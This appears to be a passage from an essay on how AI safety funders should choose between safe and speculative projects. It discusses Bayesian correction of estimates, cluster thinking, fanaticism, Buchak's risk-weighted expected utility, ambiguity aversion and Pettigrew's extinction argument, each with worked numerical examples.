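The correction is so large in these examples partly because they assume that project values follow a bell curve. If the mean value is 1 and the standard deviation is 1, almost no projects are worth 10, so a funder who sees an estimate of 10 should attribute it mostly to error. But the case for hits-based giving is that a few projects are worth many times the average. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this in a comment on Karnofsky's 2011 post. He agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior, but thought a normal prior was wrong in some important cases.

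Baseball provides an example of the problem. Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, revisited a famous attempt to predict the batting averages of 18 players from their first 45 turns at bat in 1970. Moving every player's average towards the group average of .265 made the predictions better overall. But Roberto Clemente, an outstanding hitter, had started at .400. The method predicted .290 for him, and he finished at .346. Pericchi and Pérez replaced the normal prior with heavy-tailed ones, which treat exceptional players as more likely. Predictions for average players hardly changed, those for exceptional players stayed closer to their own records, and the overall error fell by up to 7%.

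The same change can reverse the choice between the two AI safety projects. Suppose that 90% of projects come from the original bell curve, and the other 10% come from a much wider one with the same mean but a standard deviation of 10. The wide group contains most of the huge successes and most of the disasters. An estimate of 10 with an error of 5 raises the chance that the theory project belongs to this group from 10% to about 15%. If it does, its corrected value is 8.2, and if it doesn't, the value is still 1.35. Overall:

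(0.85 × 1.35) + (0.15 × 8.2) ≈ 2.4

The evaluations project is still worth about 1.8, so the theory project is now the better bet. If only 1% of projects belonged to the wide group, the theory project would be worth about 1.45, and the evaluations project would be better again. The two are equally good when the share is a little over 4%, and nobody has the data to say whether the true share in AI safety is 1% or 10%.

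Errors can be heavy-tailed too, which is a reason to trust high estimates less. In another of Neyman's models, the reader of a study doesn't know how noisy it is. True values have a standard deviation of 1, and the noise is usually one to three times as large but occasionally much larger. The expected true value peaks at 0.57, when the study's result is about 2.8. Higher results lower it, because they suggest that something went badly wrong with the study.

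A lot depends on whether enormous successes are more common than enormous mistakes in estimating. In AI safety, such mistakes are easy to make. An estimate for a research project might multiply the chance that the method works, the chance that companies adopt it, the chance that it addresses the failure that would otherwise have happened, and the amount of risk it would remove. If each guess is three times too high, the result is 81 times too high. Enormous successes are possible, but no one has yet confirmed one by measuring the change in the risk of catastrophe. That seems like a good reason to keep a large correction, though not one so large that no estimate could overcome it.

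A funder who overestimates the risk from AI will overestimate the value of most AI safety projects together, so their ranking will stay roughly the same. The mistake therefore matters less when the funder chooses among those projects than when the funder compares AI safety with malaria nets.

Choosing numbers for the correction is harder. As titotal points out, evaluators need to know how widely true effects vary and how large their own errors are, and they rarely observe either. GiveWell can at least make a rough adjustment for deworming programmes, multiplying the measured income gains by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. AI safety funders don't have even one such experiment for most of their projects. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its estimates tend to be too optimistic, which is a reason to lower them but doesn't establish by how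 much.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could make these corrections explicitly for most donations. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he described a less formal alternative, cluster thinking, which means looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the weight of each according to how uncertain it is. He contrasted this with sequence thinking, which means building one model of the decision, making a best guess at each step and accepting the conclusion.

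His example was a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that researches ways to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker might cut the estimate for vaccination by 50% twice. They might cut the estimate for space research by 95% because the calculation is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts prefer vaccination and another 95% because similar charities have a worse record. These cuts leave a quarter of the vaccination estimate and 1/8,000 of the space estimate. Even after these seemingly very cautious cuts, space research wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high. Counting everyone who might ever live in space easily produces an estimate that large.

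A cluster thinker would count the calculation as one point in favour of space research, and not a very strong one. Expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities would all count in favour of vaccination, so the cluster thinker would probably choose vaccination.

One reason to think this way is that a single missing step can break a long chain of reasoning. Karnofsky also thought that many of an action's most important effects are ones nobody has considered, and that expert opinion and past experience are often good guides to them. He compared the situation to being drunk and finding a clever argument for jumping from a height. A sensible person in that state would follow a rule against doing anything strange and dangerous, rather than look for the flaw in the argument or give it less weight.

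Cluster thinking can ignore how much is at stake. In a comment on the post, Rob Wiblin imagined astronomers discovering that the universe is vastly larger than anyone thought. A cluster thinker who had already given space research the highest mark for importance would not change their decision. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures are concentrated in the cases that matter most. Karnofsky disagreed, and thought that an ideal reasoner might well leave their decision unchanged too.

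Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at GiveWell, found a problem in the formula that Karnofsky published alongside the post. Suppose one model values a project at 1,000, give or take 10, and another values it at 10,000, give or take 100. The formula weights each model by the inverse of its squared uncertainty:

(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) / (1/10² + 1/100²) ≈ 1,089

This is almost the same as the lower figure, even though the second model is precise enough to make a value near 1,000 practically impossible. If the models are rival theories, each equally likely to be true, the expected value is 5,500. Averaging by precision makes sense for independent measurements of the same thing, but funders who disagree about AI safety usually have rival theories of how the world works.

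Karnofsky also argued that the best forecasting systems combine many models, as cluster thinking does. A commenter on the forum version of *The best cause will disappoint you* replied that those systems average predictions, while a cluster thinker averages recommendations. The difference matters because if a funder averages predictions and then maximises expected value, a single model with an extreme number can still decide the result.

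Cluster thinking seems most useful as a warning. If a calculation strongly favours an AI safety project but experienced researchers, similar past projects and common sense all count against it, the funder should look for a mistake in the calculation before paying. Cluster thinking is harder to justify as a fixed limit on how much the stakes can matter, since their size is the main reason to work on AI catastrophe.

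Karnofsky didn't want people to give up sequence thinking either. He thought it was better for generating new ideas, and that the world needed more of it. He was willing to back an idea that was probably wrong if the people behind it would keep testing and improving it, and if it didn't get in the way of better bets. This helps explain how he could distrust speculative estimates in 2014 and defend funding likely failures in 2016.

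### Are the probabilities too small to count?

A different worry is that expected value gives too much weight to tiny chances of enormous benefits, even when the estimates are right. Harris's summary of a paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson uses the example of a donor with £1,500. The donor could buy mosquito nets, which would probably save a life, or support an attempt to simulate brains on computers so that valuable lives could continue far into the future. The simulation project is probably physically impossible, but it has the higher expected value if its potential benefits are large enough.

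Philosophers call a view fanatical if it prefers any chance, however small, of a large enough benefit to any guaranteed benefit. Expected value maximisation is fanatical unless there is a limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Most people find fanaticism hard to accept, but *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that the alternatives are worse.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* explains part of the difficulty. In its example, someone has a ticket for one more year of happy life. They can repeatedly exchange their ticket for one that offers ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work. Each trade seems worthwhile, but after 50,000 trades their chance of living any longer is less than one in a billion trillion.

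There are only two ways to avoid that result. One is to refuse one of the trades, which means giving up a tenfold gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The other is to say that each ticket is better than the one before, but the final ticket isn't better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas don't think any of these options is comfortable.

Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose extra value counts for less as the total value in the world grows. A donor choosing between two charities might then need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt, because their lives are part of the total. But Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, found that the general principles behind two of the main arguments for fanaticism are inconsistent with fanaticism itself, although weaker versions of those principles do support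 it.

One popular way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Hayley Clatterbuck, a philosopher at Rethink Priorities, has defended this rounding down by appealing to the limits of what people can know. When the evidence is too weak to distinguish one chance in a trillion from no chance, a precise figure overstates what anyone knows. This defense doesn't require claiming that a real one-in-a-trillion chance is worthless. Like Karnofsky's correction, it gives little weight to estimates with little evidence behind them.

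It isn't obvious where to draw the line. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring any chance below 1 in 10,000, or one basis point. A project that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 basis point would be at his limit. If that project costs $10 million and the benefit is proportional to the money, a $1,000 donation lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million, far below the limit.

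But the donor's chance is this small only because the project has been divided into 10,000 shares. If every donor rounded their chance down to zero, nobody would fund the project, even if they all agreed it was worth $10 million. Voters in a large country also have a tiny chance of deciding an election, and few people think this makes elections unimportant.

The result also depends on which probability a funder rounds down. A funder who ignores unlikely outcomes would still care about a 10% chance of AI catastrophe, and would still prefer a 9.99% chance, since neither figure is tiny. Only a funder who ignores small chances of making a difference would dismiss a project that lowers the risk by that much.

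Most AI safety projects can therefore be justified without fanaticism. They aim at a risk that many people put at more than one in a thousand, and they usually have a plausible account of how they would reduce it. The dispute matters when a project has no such account and relies on the number of people who might live over billions of years to make up for that. Clatterbuck's point about evidence applies more widely, because nobody can measure the difference between a 10% risk and a 9.99% risk. A funder who claims that a project will lower the risk by a basis point should be able to explain why the project is more likely to lower the risk than raise it.

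### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Some philosophers think funders in this position shouldn't try to maximise expected value. Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad's *Tough Enough?* examines robust satisficing, a rule that analysts at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere use for long-term planning. A planner who follows it looks for an option that does acceptably well under a wide range of assumptions, instead of the best option under one set.

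Suppose a funder has three theories of how safety research affects the risk of catastrophe, and no idea how likely each one is. The evaluations project would cut the risk by 1 basis point under the first two theories and by 2 under the third. The alignment theory project would not cut it at all under the first two, but would cut it by 12 under the third. If the funder considers 1 basis point good enough, robust satisficing favours evaluations. Giving the theories equal probability would favour alignment theory, which would average 4 basis points against 1.3 for evaluations.

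This is closer than the optimizer's curse to a direct argument for safe bets, but it depends on some awkward choices. If "good enough" meant 3 basis points, the evaluations project would fail under every theory and the alignment project would pass under one. The result can also change if the funder splits the third theory into several versions and counts each separately. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss two deeper problems. The rule may appeal to people only because they assume that an option which does well under most theories will *probably* do well, which means they are still using probabilities. It is also unclear why anyone should settle for "good enough" instead of looking for the option that does best overall, with robustness as one of the things they care about.

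They suggest some answers, including an analogy with voting in which each theory gets a vote on the decision. Voting is a reasonable way to treat people who disagree, but it is less clear that a theory should get a vote just because someone thought of it.

Anthony DiGiovanni's 2025 essays on unawareness raise a more radical doubt. Calculating expected value requires a list of possible outcomes, but people haven't thought of many of the most important outcomes and understand others only vaguely. An evaluations project might help regulators, give companies false confidence, change which country leads in AI, or affect the distant future in ways that no one today can describe. DiGiovanni argues that when an altruist tries to count all these effects, there is often no fact about whether the project's expected value is higher or lower than that of doing nothing, and that the altruist should then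 suspend judgment.

Having no idea whether unknown effects are good or bad is different from having evidence that they are equally likely to be either, so it doesn't justify assuming that they cancel out and relying on the known effects alone. If two options were exactly balanced, a small improvement to one would decide between them. But when a funder compares two research programmes that might change the whole future in unknown ways, saving a few thousand dollars on one doesn't seem to settle which is better.

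Another reply, suggested by Karnofsky's 2014 post, is that expert opinion and rules of thumb can help people predict effects they haven't thought of. DiGiovanni doubts that they can do this for effects on the whole future, because nobody has ever received feedback on that scale. This objection seems right for the distant future but is much less convincing for a question such as whether a test will catch dangerous behaviour in next year's models. Many funders could defend their grants by their effects over the next few decades alone.

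Even if DiGiovanni is right, the argument doesn't favour safe bets over long shots, because it weakens the case for both. Safe bets such as think-tank reports and training programmes can also have effects on the distant future that nobody has imagined, and so can a decision to fund nothing.

### Unreliable estimates and risky projects

None of these views gives a funder reason to reject the earlier gamble, with its 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, for the certain grant that prevents 400, if the gamble's odds are known. Suppose thousands of similar gambles have paid off exactly 10% of the time. The gamble is still very risky, but the estimate of its value is excellent. The Bayesian correction would leave that estimate at almost exactly 500 deaths prevented. Karnofsky says sequence and cluster thinking agree when a calculation is solid enough, so cluster thinking favours the gamble too.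 A 10% chance is far too large to round down, and robust satisficing is meant for cases where nobody knows the odds. A funder who still preferred the certain grant would need some other reason, such as an aversion to risk.

The correction can also count against projects that seem safe because they are sure to produce something. Estimates of how a reliable training fellowship or a think tank that always publishes on time affects the risk of catastrophe may be as speculative as estimates for an ambitious alignment theory.

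So distrust of speculative estimates is mostly a reason to estimate expected value better. In practice it will often favour safer projects, because good evidence is easier to find for work that people have done before. When the evidence for a long shot is weak, a funder can pay for a small test before deciding on the full grant.

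## Being averse to risk

A funder can accept every number in a calculation and still dislike the bet it favors. Someone who chooses to prevent 400 deaths for certain, instead of taking a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, may know that this saves fewer lives on average but care more about what happens if things go badly than if they go well.

Philosophers disagree about whether risk aversion is reasonable for someone trying to help other people. A risk-averse funder's choice also depends on what they want to avoid, since fear of a terrible future and fear of wasting their own money can lead to opposite choices.

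### Buchak's formula

Economists usually explain risk aversion by the falling value of money. A second million dollars improves most people's lives less than the first, so a certain million can be better than an even chance of two million or nothing. This explanation doesn't apply to the two grants, because the 5,000th death matters as much as the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak has a different explanation, which she applies to philanthropy in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023). She thinks people can reasonably give good outcomes less weight than their probability.

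To use her method, list the possible outcomes from worst to best. Start with the value of the worst outcome, since you are sure to get at least that. Then add each improvement on it, weighted according to your chance of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility. The outcomes run from x₁, the worst, to xₙ, the best, and u(x) is the value of outcome x. P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or something better, and so on up to Pₙ. The risk function r turns each probability into a weight. It must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it can't fall as the probability rises.

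If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person has a function that curves upwards, such as r(p) = p², so an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%. For the gamble that might prevent 5,000 deaths, the worst outcome is 0 and the chance of doing better is 10%:

0 + 0.1² × 5,000 = 50

The certain grant is still worth 400, far more than the gamble. This funder would even choose to prevent 51 deaths for certain over a gamble that prevents 500 on average. Squaring the probabilities is equivalent to playing the gamble twice and keeping the worse result.

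The formula also penalises projects that could do harm. The worst result of the free deception tests from earlier was a rise of 1 basis point in the risk of catastrophe. They had a 70% chance of doing better than that, and a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 2. Squaring those probabilities cuts their value from 0.9 basis points to:

−1 + (0.7² × 1) + (0.6² × 2) = 0.21

Part of the case for Buchak's theory is that it fits choices many people find sensible. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) illustrates this with a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each pair, taking the riskier option means giving up an 11% chance of $1 million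 for a 10% chance of $5 million. Someone who maximised expected value would therefore take the riskier option both times or neither time, however they valued money. Buchak's formula allows both of the common preferences, because a 1% chance of nothing can matter more when the alternative is a sure thing.

Risk aversion that is sensible with your own money may not be sensible when you are acting for others. Snowden (2015) argued that it is unjustified when a person's aims are altruistic, although some caution in the short term might keep donors motivated to give.

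Even a very risk-averse funder should care less about the risk of each grant when it makes many grants. Suppose a foundation can fund either 100 of the certain grants, preventing 40,000 deaths, or 100 independent gambles, which would prevent 50,000 deaths on average, with a standard deviation of 15,000. If the foundation squares probabilities for the whole set, the gambles are worth as much as preventing about 41,500 deaths for certain, so it should choose them. It would choose the certain grants only if it judged each grant separately, and it's hard to see why the people whose lives are at stake would want that.

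### Bad futures and wasted efforts

The calculations so far include only what a grant achieves. Fire insurance is a good choice for someone who fears losing their home, but a poor one for someone who hates wasting money, because they will probably get nothing back.

Philanthropists can be averse to risk in two ways. Outcome risk aversion means giving extra weight to bad states of the world, whoever causes or prevents them. Difference-making risk aversion is the dislike of failed grants. It means giving extra weight to the possibility that your own action achieves nothing or does harm.

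Buchak compares three kinds of programme that make the two attitudes easy to tell apart. Suppose the world has a 10% chance of a disaster worth −100, an 80% chance of an ordinary future worth 0 and a 10% chance of a wonderful future worth 100. All three programmes add 1 to the expected value, but a funder who squares probabilities and cares about outcomes values them very differently:

| Programme | What it does | Risk-weighted gain |
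|---|---|---|
| Insurance | cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 9% | 1.81 |
| Steady improvement | makes the ordinary future better by 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Lottery ticket | raises the chance of the wonderful future from 10% to 11% | 0.21 |

The insurance will probably make no difference, but it's the best choice for someone who is averse to bad outcomes. Buchak points out that people who seek risk would prefer the lottery ticket, so neither attitude to risk makes the steady programme the best of the three. Much of AI safety is insurance in this sense. A funder who worries about how badly the future could go has more reason than an expected value maximiser to pay for it, even though most of the money will go to work that turns out to be unnecessary or ineffective.

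### If the future is either a catastrophe or not

Now consider a choice between two AI safety projects. Suppose AI either causes a catastrophe or doesn't, all catastrophes are equally bad, and all futures without one are equally good. The risk is 20%. An evaluations project would certainly cut it by 10 basis points, to 19.9%. An alignment theory project has a 1% chance of cutting it by 10 percentage points and a 99% chance of doing nothing. If the funder pays for the theory project, the risk is:

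(0.99 × 20%) + (0.01 × 10%) = 19.9%

The two projects leave the world with the same chance of catastrophe. Any rule that ranks a higher chance of the good outcome above a lower one has to rank them equally, however risk-averse it is. In Buchak's formula, if a catastrophe is worth 0 and a good future is worth 1, each project has a value of r(0.801) for any function r. If the theory project's chance of success were 1.1%, the risk of catastrophe would be 19.89% instead of 19.9%, and even the most cautious person should prefer that project.

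The evaluations project is safer only from the funder's point of view, because the funder can be sure of having lowered the risk. If the funder weights each possible *cut* in the risk by the square of its probability, the evaluations project is worth 10 basis points and the theory project only 0.1. This funder would even choose a project that was certain to cut the risk by 0.2 basis points over the theory project. The chance of catastrophe would then be 19.998% instead of 19.9%, so the funder would be giving up nearly all of the expected reduction to know that the money did something.

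Even difference-making risk aversion favours the certain project only if lowering the probability of catastrophe counts as making a difference. Some people might count only preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. If neither project can cause a catastrophe, the evaluations project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing one. So does the theory project, since 1% of 10% is 1 in 1,000. A funder who insists on a good chance of actually preventing a catastrophe will find both projects nearly hopeless.

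The argument no longer holds if there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, extinction 0 and permanent tyranny −100, with probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%. A modest safety project would move 1 percentage point of probability from extinction to flourishing. A plan to put all advanced AI under one authority would move 3 points from extinction to flourishing, but another 2 from extinction to tyranny. Both add 1 to the expected value. If we instead weight outcomes by squaring the probability of doing at least as well as each one, the modest project adds 1.61 and the central authority adds only 0.97.

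Outcome risk aversion can therefore be a reason to avoid a bold policy when that policy makes the worst future more likely. A policy campaign whose only likely failure is being ignored doesn't do this.

The argument also assumes that the funder knows the probabilities and that the projects being compared all aim to prevent the same catastrophe. Both assumptions are often false.

### When nobody knows the odds

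Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You choose a colour and win $100 if you draw a ball of that colour. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whichever colour they choose, although they have no reason to think that either colour is rarer in the second. This preference for known probabilities is called ambiguity aversion.

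Buchak represents it by giving a person a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. The person works out the expected value at each end of the range and averages the two:

value = (1 − α) × lowest expected value + α × highest expected value

The number α measures optimism about unknown odds. A person with an α below 0.5 is ambiguity-averse. Suppose the gamble that might prevent 5,000 deaths has an unknown chance of success between 2% and 18%. Its expected value is between 100 and 900 deaths prevented. A funder with an α of 0.5 would value it at 500, but one with an α of 0.25 would value it at (0.75 × 100) + (0.25 × 900) = 300. The second funder would prefer the grant that is certain to prevent 400.

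Ambiguity aversion is a more direct reason to choose safe bets than risk aversion is. In Buchak's comparison, if nobody knows exactly how much the insurance and the lottery ticket change the odds, an ambiguity-averse person who is neutral about risk prefers steady improvement to both. Someone who is also risk-averse may still prefer the insurance, depending on which attitude is stronger.

However, the future is already ambiguous before anyone makes a grant. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that there is no particular reason to think work against extinction makes the future more ambiguous overall, and that it could make the future less ambiguous. Suppose credible estimates of the risk of catastrophe run from 5% to 35%. One project would certainly cut the risk by 2 percentage points. Another would cut it by a tenth, which could be anywhere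 from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

The second project's effect is more uncertain, so a funder who wants a guaranteed effect should choose the first. But if the most pessimistic estimate is right, the first project leaves a risk of 33% and the second leaves 31.5%. A funder who worries about that case should choose the second project, because it reduces the risk most when the risk is highest.

As with risk aversion, the effect of ambiguity aversion depends on what the funder is averse to. It favours well-tested AI safety projects mainly when the funder dislikes ambiguity about their own effect, or when the untested project might make things worse in the situations the funder fears most.

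### What the attitudes do to real comparisons

Laura Duffy tried to quantify these attitudes in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a 2023 report from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises philanthropists. She compared work on catastrophic risks with work on global health and animal welfare.

For each area she modelled projects with different levels of risk. The "risky" catastrophe project had a higher expected value than the "conservative" one, but a lower chance of having any effect and more doubt about whether the effect would be good. She modelled each twice, once assuming the benefits would last 100 to 1,000 years and once assuming 10,000 to 100,000 years.

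Duffy then applied several rules. One applies Buchak's formula to the state of the world, which depends on whether hens and shrimp are suffering and whether humanity has lost its future. Another, which she developed with her colleague Hayley Clatterbuck, applies the formula to the difference a donation makes, so work on existential risk counts only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Under a third rule, lowering the probability of a catastrophe counts, but the most pessimistic estimates of how much a project lowers it get extra weight.

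The scores below are orders of magnitude per $1,000 donated. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between rules, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Project | Expected value | Must prevent a catastrophe | Must lower the risk, high ambiguity aversion | Averse to bad outcomes | Averse to bad outcomes, high ambiguity aversion |
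|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-lasting benefits | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative, long-lasting benefits | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter benefits | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative, shorter benefits | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Aversion to bad outcomes doesn't by itself change which project ranks higher. The risky project still beats the conservative one by about a factor of ten, roughly as we'd expect from the two-outcome argument.

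Aversion to the risk that a donation won't prevent a catastrophe has a much larger effect, but it rules out the whole field rather than favouring the conservative project. Suppose you would give up saving 10 people for certain only if you had at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000. This isn't an extreme attitude, since an expected value maximiser would need a 1% chance and someone who squares probabilities would need 10%. Under this rule you wouldn't donate to any of the four catastrophe projects. A donor with this attitude has a reason to buy malaria nets, but not to move from alignment theory to evaluations.

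The choice within AI safety changes most when the probabilities are uncertain. At high levels of ambiguity aversion, the conservative projects keep nearly all of their value while the risky ones become worse than doing nothing. The risky projects can score below zero only because they might backfire. A project that could never do harm would be worth at least zero under all these rules, even in the last column, where the funder cares about the state of the world. But every score in that column is a change from doing nothing, so the extra weight seems to fall on the cases where the project does worst, instead of the cases where the world is in most danger.

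Duffy says many of her inputs are guesses. The model also leaves out indirect effects and the possibility that extra money does less good as a field grows. The catastrophe projects aren't specifically AI projects, either. The exact scores don't deserve much trust, but the pattern suggests that a cautious AI safety funder should look less at whether a project might fail and more at whether anyone can be confident that it helps more than it harms.

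### Should funders care about making a difference themselves?

Greaves and colleagues think that someone whose only aim is to make the world better shouldn't be risk-averse about their own impact. One of their examples uses a coin toss. If you do nothing, the world will be worth 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. You can choose one of two actions:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
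| Value of the world if you do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Value if you choose A | 20 | 10 |
| Value if you choose B | 10 | 30 |

Option A gives the world an even chance of being worth 10 or 20, and option B gives it an even chance of being worth 10 or 30. B is better for the world because it *stochastically dominates* A, which means it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. But A always adds 10, while B adds either 0 or 30. If you square the probabilities of the difference you make, B is worth only 7.5 and A is worth 10, so you choose A.

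Groups of risk-averse people can do even worse. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both people choose it, exactly one will succeed. Two people averse to making no difference will both choose the safe project, and together they will save four lives but do some harm. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives with no harm.

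AI safety funders could easily end up in this position. Suppose there are two rival theories of how to align an AI system, and one of them must be right. If two funders each back a different theory, one funder is certain to succeed. But if each is put off by the 50% chance that their own theory is wrong, they may both fund modest projects that achieve less.

Greaves and colleagues suspect that people with these preferences partly want their own lives to be meaningful. They understand this wish but doubt that it makes much sense for someone who hoped to find meaning by helping others. Making a choice that is worse for the people you want to help is a strange way to find meaning in helping them.

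Clatterbuck defends difference-making in several ways. People usually know more about the effects of their own actions than about the state of the whole world, so trying to make a reliable difference might be a good practical way to improve it. People also judge others' actions this way. If a philanthropist moved millions of dollars from malnourished children to insects that have a 1% chance of being sentient, many of us would object that the money was almost certainly doing nothing. That objection has little to do with wanting our own lives to be meaningful. Some people also think that improvement matters morally, in addition to how good things end up.

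She also replies that the coin example depends on an unusual connection between the action and the rest of the world, since B pays off exactly when the world would otherwise be worse. If a project's success has nothing to do with how well the rest of the world is going, a safe choice will often avoid this problem. But Buchak cites a result by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that limits this reply. For any two options with different expected values, some amount and kind of uncertainty about the rest of the world would make the one with the higher expected value stochastically dominant.

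Clatterbuck doesn't consider any of her defences conclusive. The practical one is the most useful for AI safety, since a funder who insists on reliable signs of progress may avoid some harmful projects. But in the two-outcome case, we already know how each project affects the world, so the practical rule doesn't help. A funder who insists on being certain to make a difference in that case accepts a greater chance of catastrophe.

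### Could caution count against preventing extinction?

Outcome risk aversion usually makes preventing disasters more important, but it may not if survival could lead to something worse than extinction. Pettigrew (2022) uses this possibility in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* to challenge longtermists, who think the most urgent priority is to ensure a long and good future.

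Richard Pettigrew considers four futures. In the best, ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years, which is worth 10¹⁹ years of very happy life. In the worst, the same number suffer for the same time, which is worth −10¹⁹. The other two are a mediocre future and extinction within a century, and their values are tiny by comparison. He gives extinction a probability of 1 in 100, the happy future 1 in 100,000 and the miserable future 1 in 10 million. Almost all of the rest goes to the mediocre future.

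Suppose a donation could lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raise the chances of the other futures in proportion. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so the donation adds about a billion happy years to the expected value.

Pettigrew then applies Buchak's formula with r(p) = p¹·⁵, which is less risk-averse than squaring. The weight on the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so making survival more likely makes the future look worse. A charity that worked towards a peaceful end to humanity would rank above one that tried to prevent extinction.

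Pettigrew finds that the result still holds when the probability of extinction or the size of the donation's effect changes. It is less robust if the donation also improves the futures in which humanity survives, or if achievements such as art and science make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable.

The result also depends on how unlikely he makes the happy future. If we keep his values and his risk function, and keep misery 100 times less likely than happiness, the result reverses once the happy future has a probability above about 1 in 10,000. If we square probabilities instead, it reverses at about 1 in 100. Anyone who thinks humanity has a decent chance of a wonderful future can be quite risk-averse and still want to prevent extinction.

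Pettigrew says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw, and he isn't recommending extinction. Many readers will take the result as evidence against one of its assumptions. A more modest lesson for AI safety funders is that outcome risk aversion makes it more important to prevent futures full of suffering or oppression, not only to keep humanity alive.

His second argument is more ambitious because it is meant to apply even to people who aren't risk-averse. He imagines a climber roped to seven others whom she is leading up a dangerous mountain. She can't consult them before deciding whether to go on, but she knows that five of the group would take the risk and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to those who are more risk-averse. Most people are somewhat risk-averse, and future people probably will be too,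 so anyone whose choices affect them should be cautious.

Mogensen replies that Pettigrew's method doesn't really respect other people's attitudes to risk. Suppose two people each have a welfare level of 5, and you could toss a coin that would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both are risk-averse and square the probability of the better outcome, so each values the coin toss at 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. But the coin toss is certain to raise their total welfare from 10 to 11. Pettigrew's method adds up everyone's welfare before applying risk aversion to the total, so it favours the coin toss even though both people would reject it.

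You could respect people's wishes by working out what each person would prefer and combining the results, but you would then sometimes have to choose an option that is certain to produce less total welfare. Pettigrew's opponents want to maximise total welfare, so they can't accept that.

Asking what future people would want also raises a problem. Whether most of them ever exist depends on what we choose, and Mogensen argues that a person has no level of welfare in a future where they don't exist. We therefore can't calculate how they would value the whole gamble. He examines one way around this and finds that it can rank a gamble lower just because one possible outcome adds a person with a life worth living.

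This is a good reply to the claim that everyone should be cautious on behalf of future people. It doesn't affect Pettigrew's first argument, because that argument is about donors who are risk-averse themselves.

### Why cautious donors might split their money

An expected value maximiser with a small sum to give will usually give all of it to the best charity, unless extra money there does less and less good. Buchak shows that risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can each be a reason to split the money between charities.

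Suppose you have $200 to divide between two charities. Each charity does either 1 or 2 units of good per $100, with equal probability, so you will do 3 units on average however you divide the money. A risk-averse way to value each option is to count its worst outcome in full and multiply each further unit of good by the square of the probability of getting it. Giving everything to one charity is then worth 2.5, and splitting the money is worth about 2.63 if the charities' results are independent. If one charity does well exactly when the other does badly, splitting guarantees 3. Splitting can still be the better choice if one of the charities is slightly worse on average.

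Splitting a donation between two charities doesn't reduce risk if they always succeed or fail together. Likewise, funding two interpretability teams may be little safer than funding one if both rely on the same assumption about how models store information.

For someone averse to ambiguity, the case for splitting money between two charities depends on whether their unknown probabilities are connected. Suppose the first charity's chance of doing well is either 25% or 75%, you don't know which, and the second charity's chance is whatever brings the total to 100%. Giving everything to one charity has an expected value of either 2.5 or 3.5, while splitting the money has an expected value of exactly 3. If the probabilities are unrelated, splitting doesn't reduce the ambiguity in this way, so it loses its advantage.

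These examples assume that nothing else is uncertain, or that donors care only about what their own money does. A donor who is averse to bad outcomes also has to consider what everyone else is funding. Buchak notes that if other people are giving heavily to one of two charities, the best way to hedge may be to give everything to the other. So if large funders have put most of their alignment money into one approach, a cautious small donor may do best by giving only to a rival approach.

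## Spreading effort across approaches

Even a donor with no aversion to risk may do best by backing a neglected rival to the most popular approach. Preventing a catastrophe doesn't require any particular project to succeed, so it makes sense to judge how safe a bet the field's projects are together, not one by one. A project that will probably fail may protect the world better than another fairly safe bet if it would work when everything else fails.

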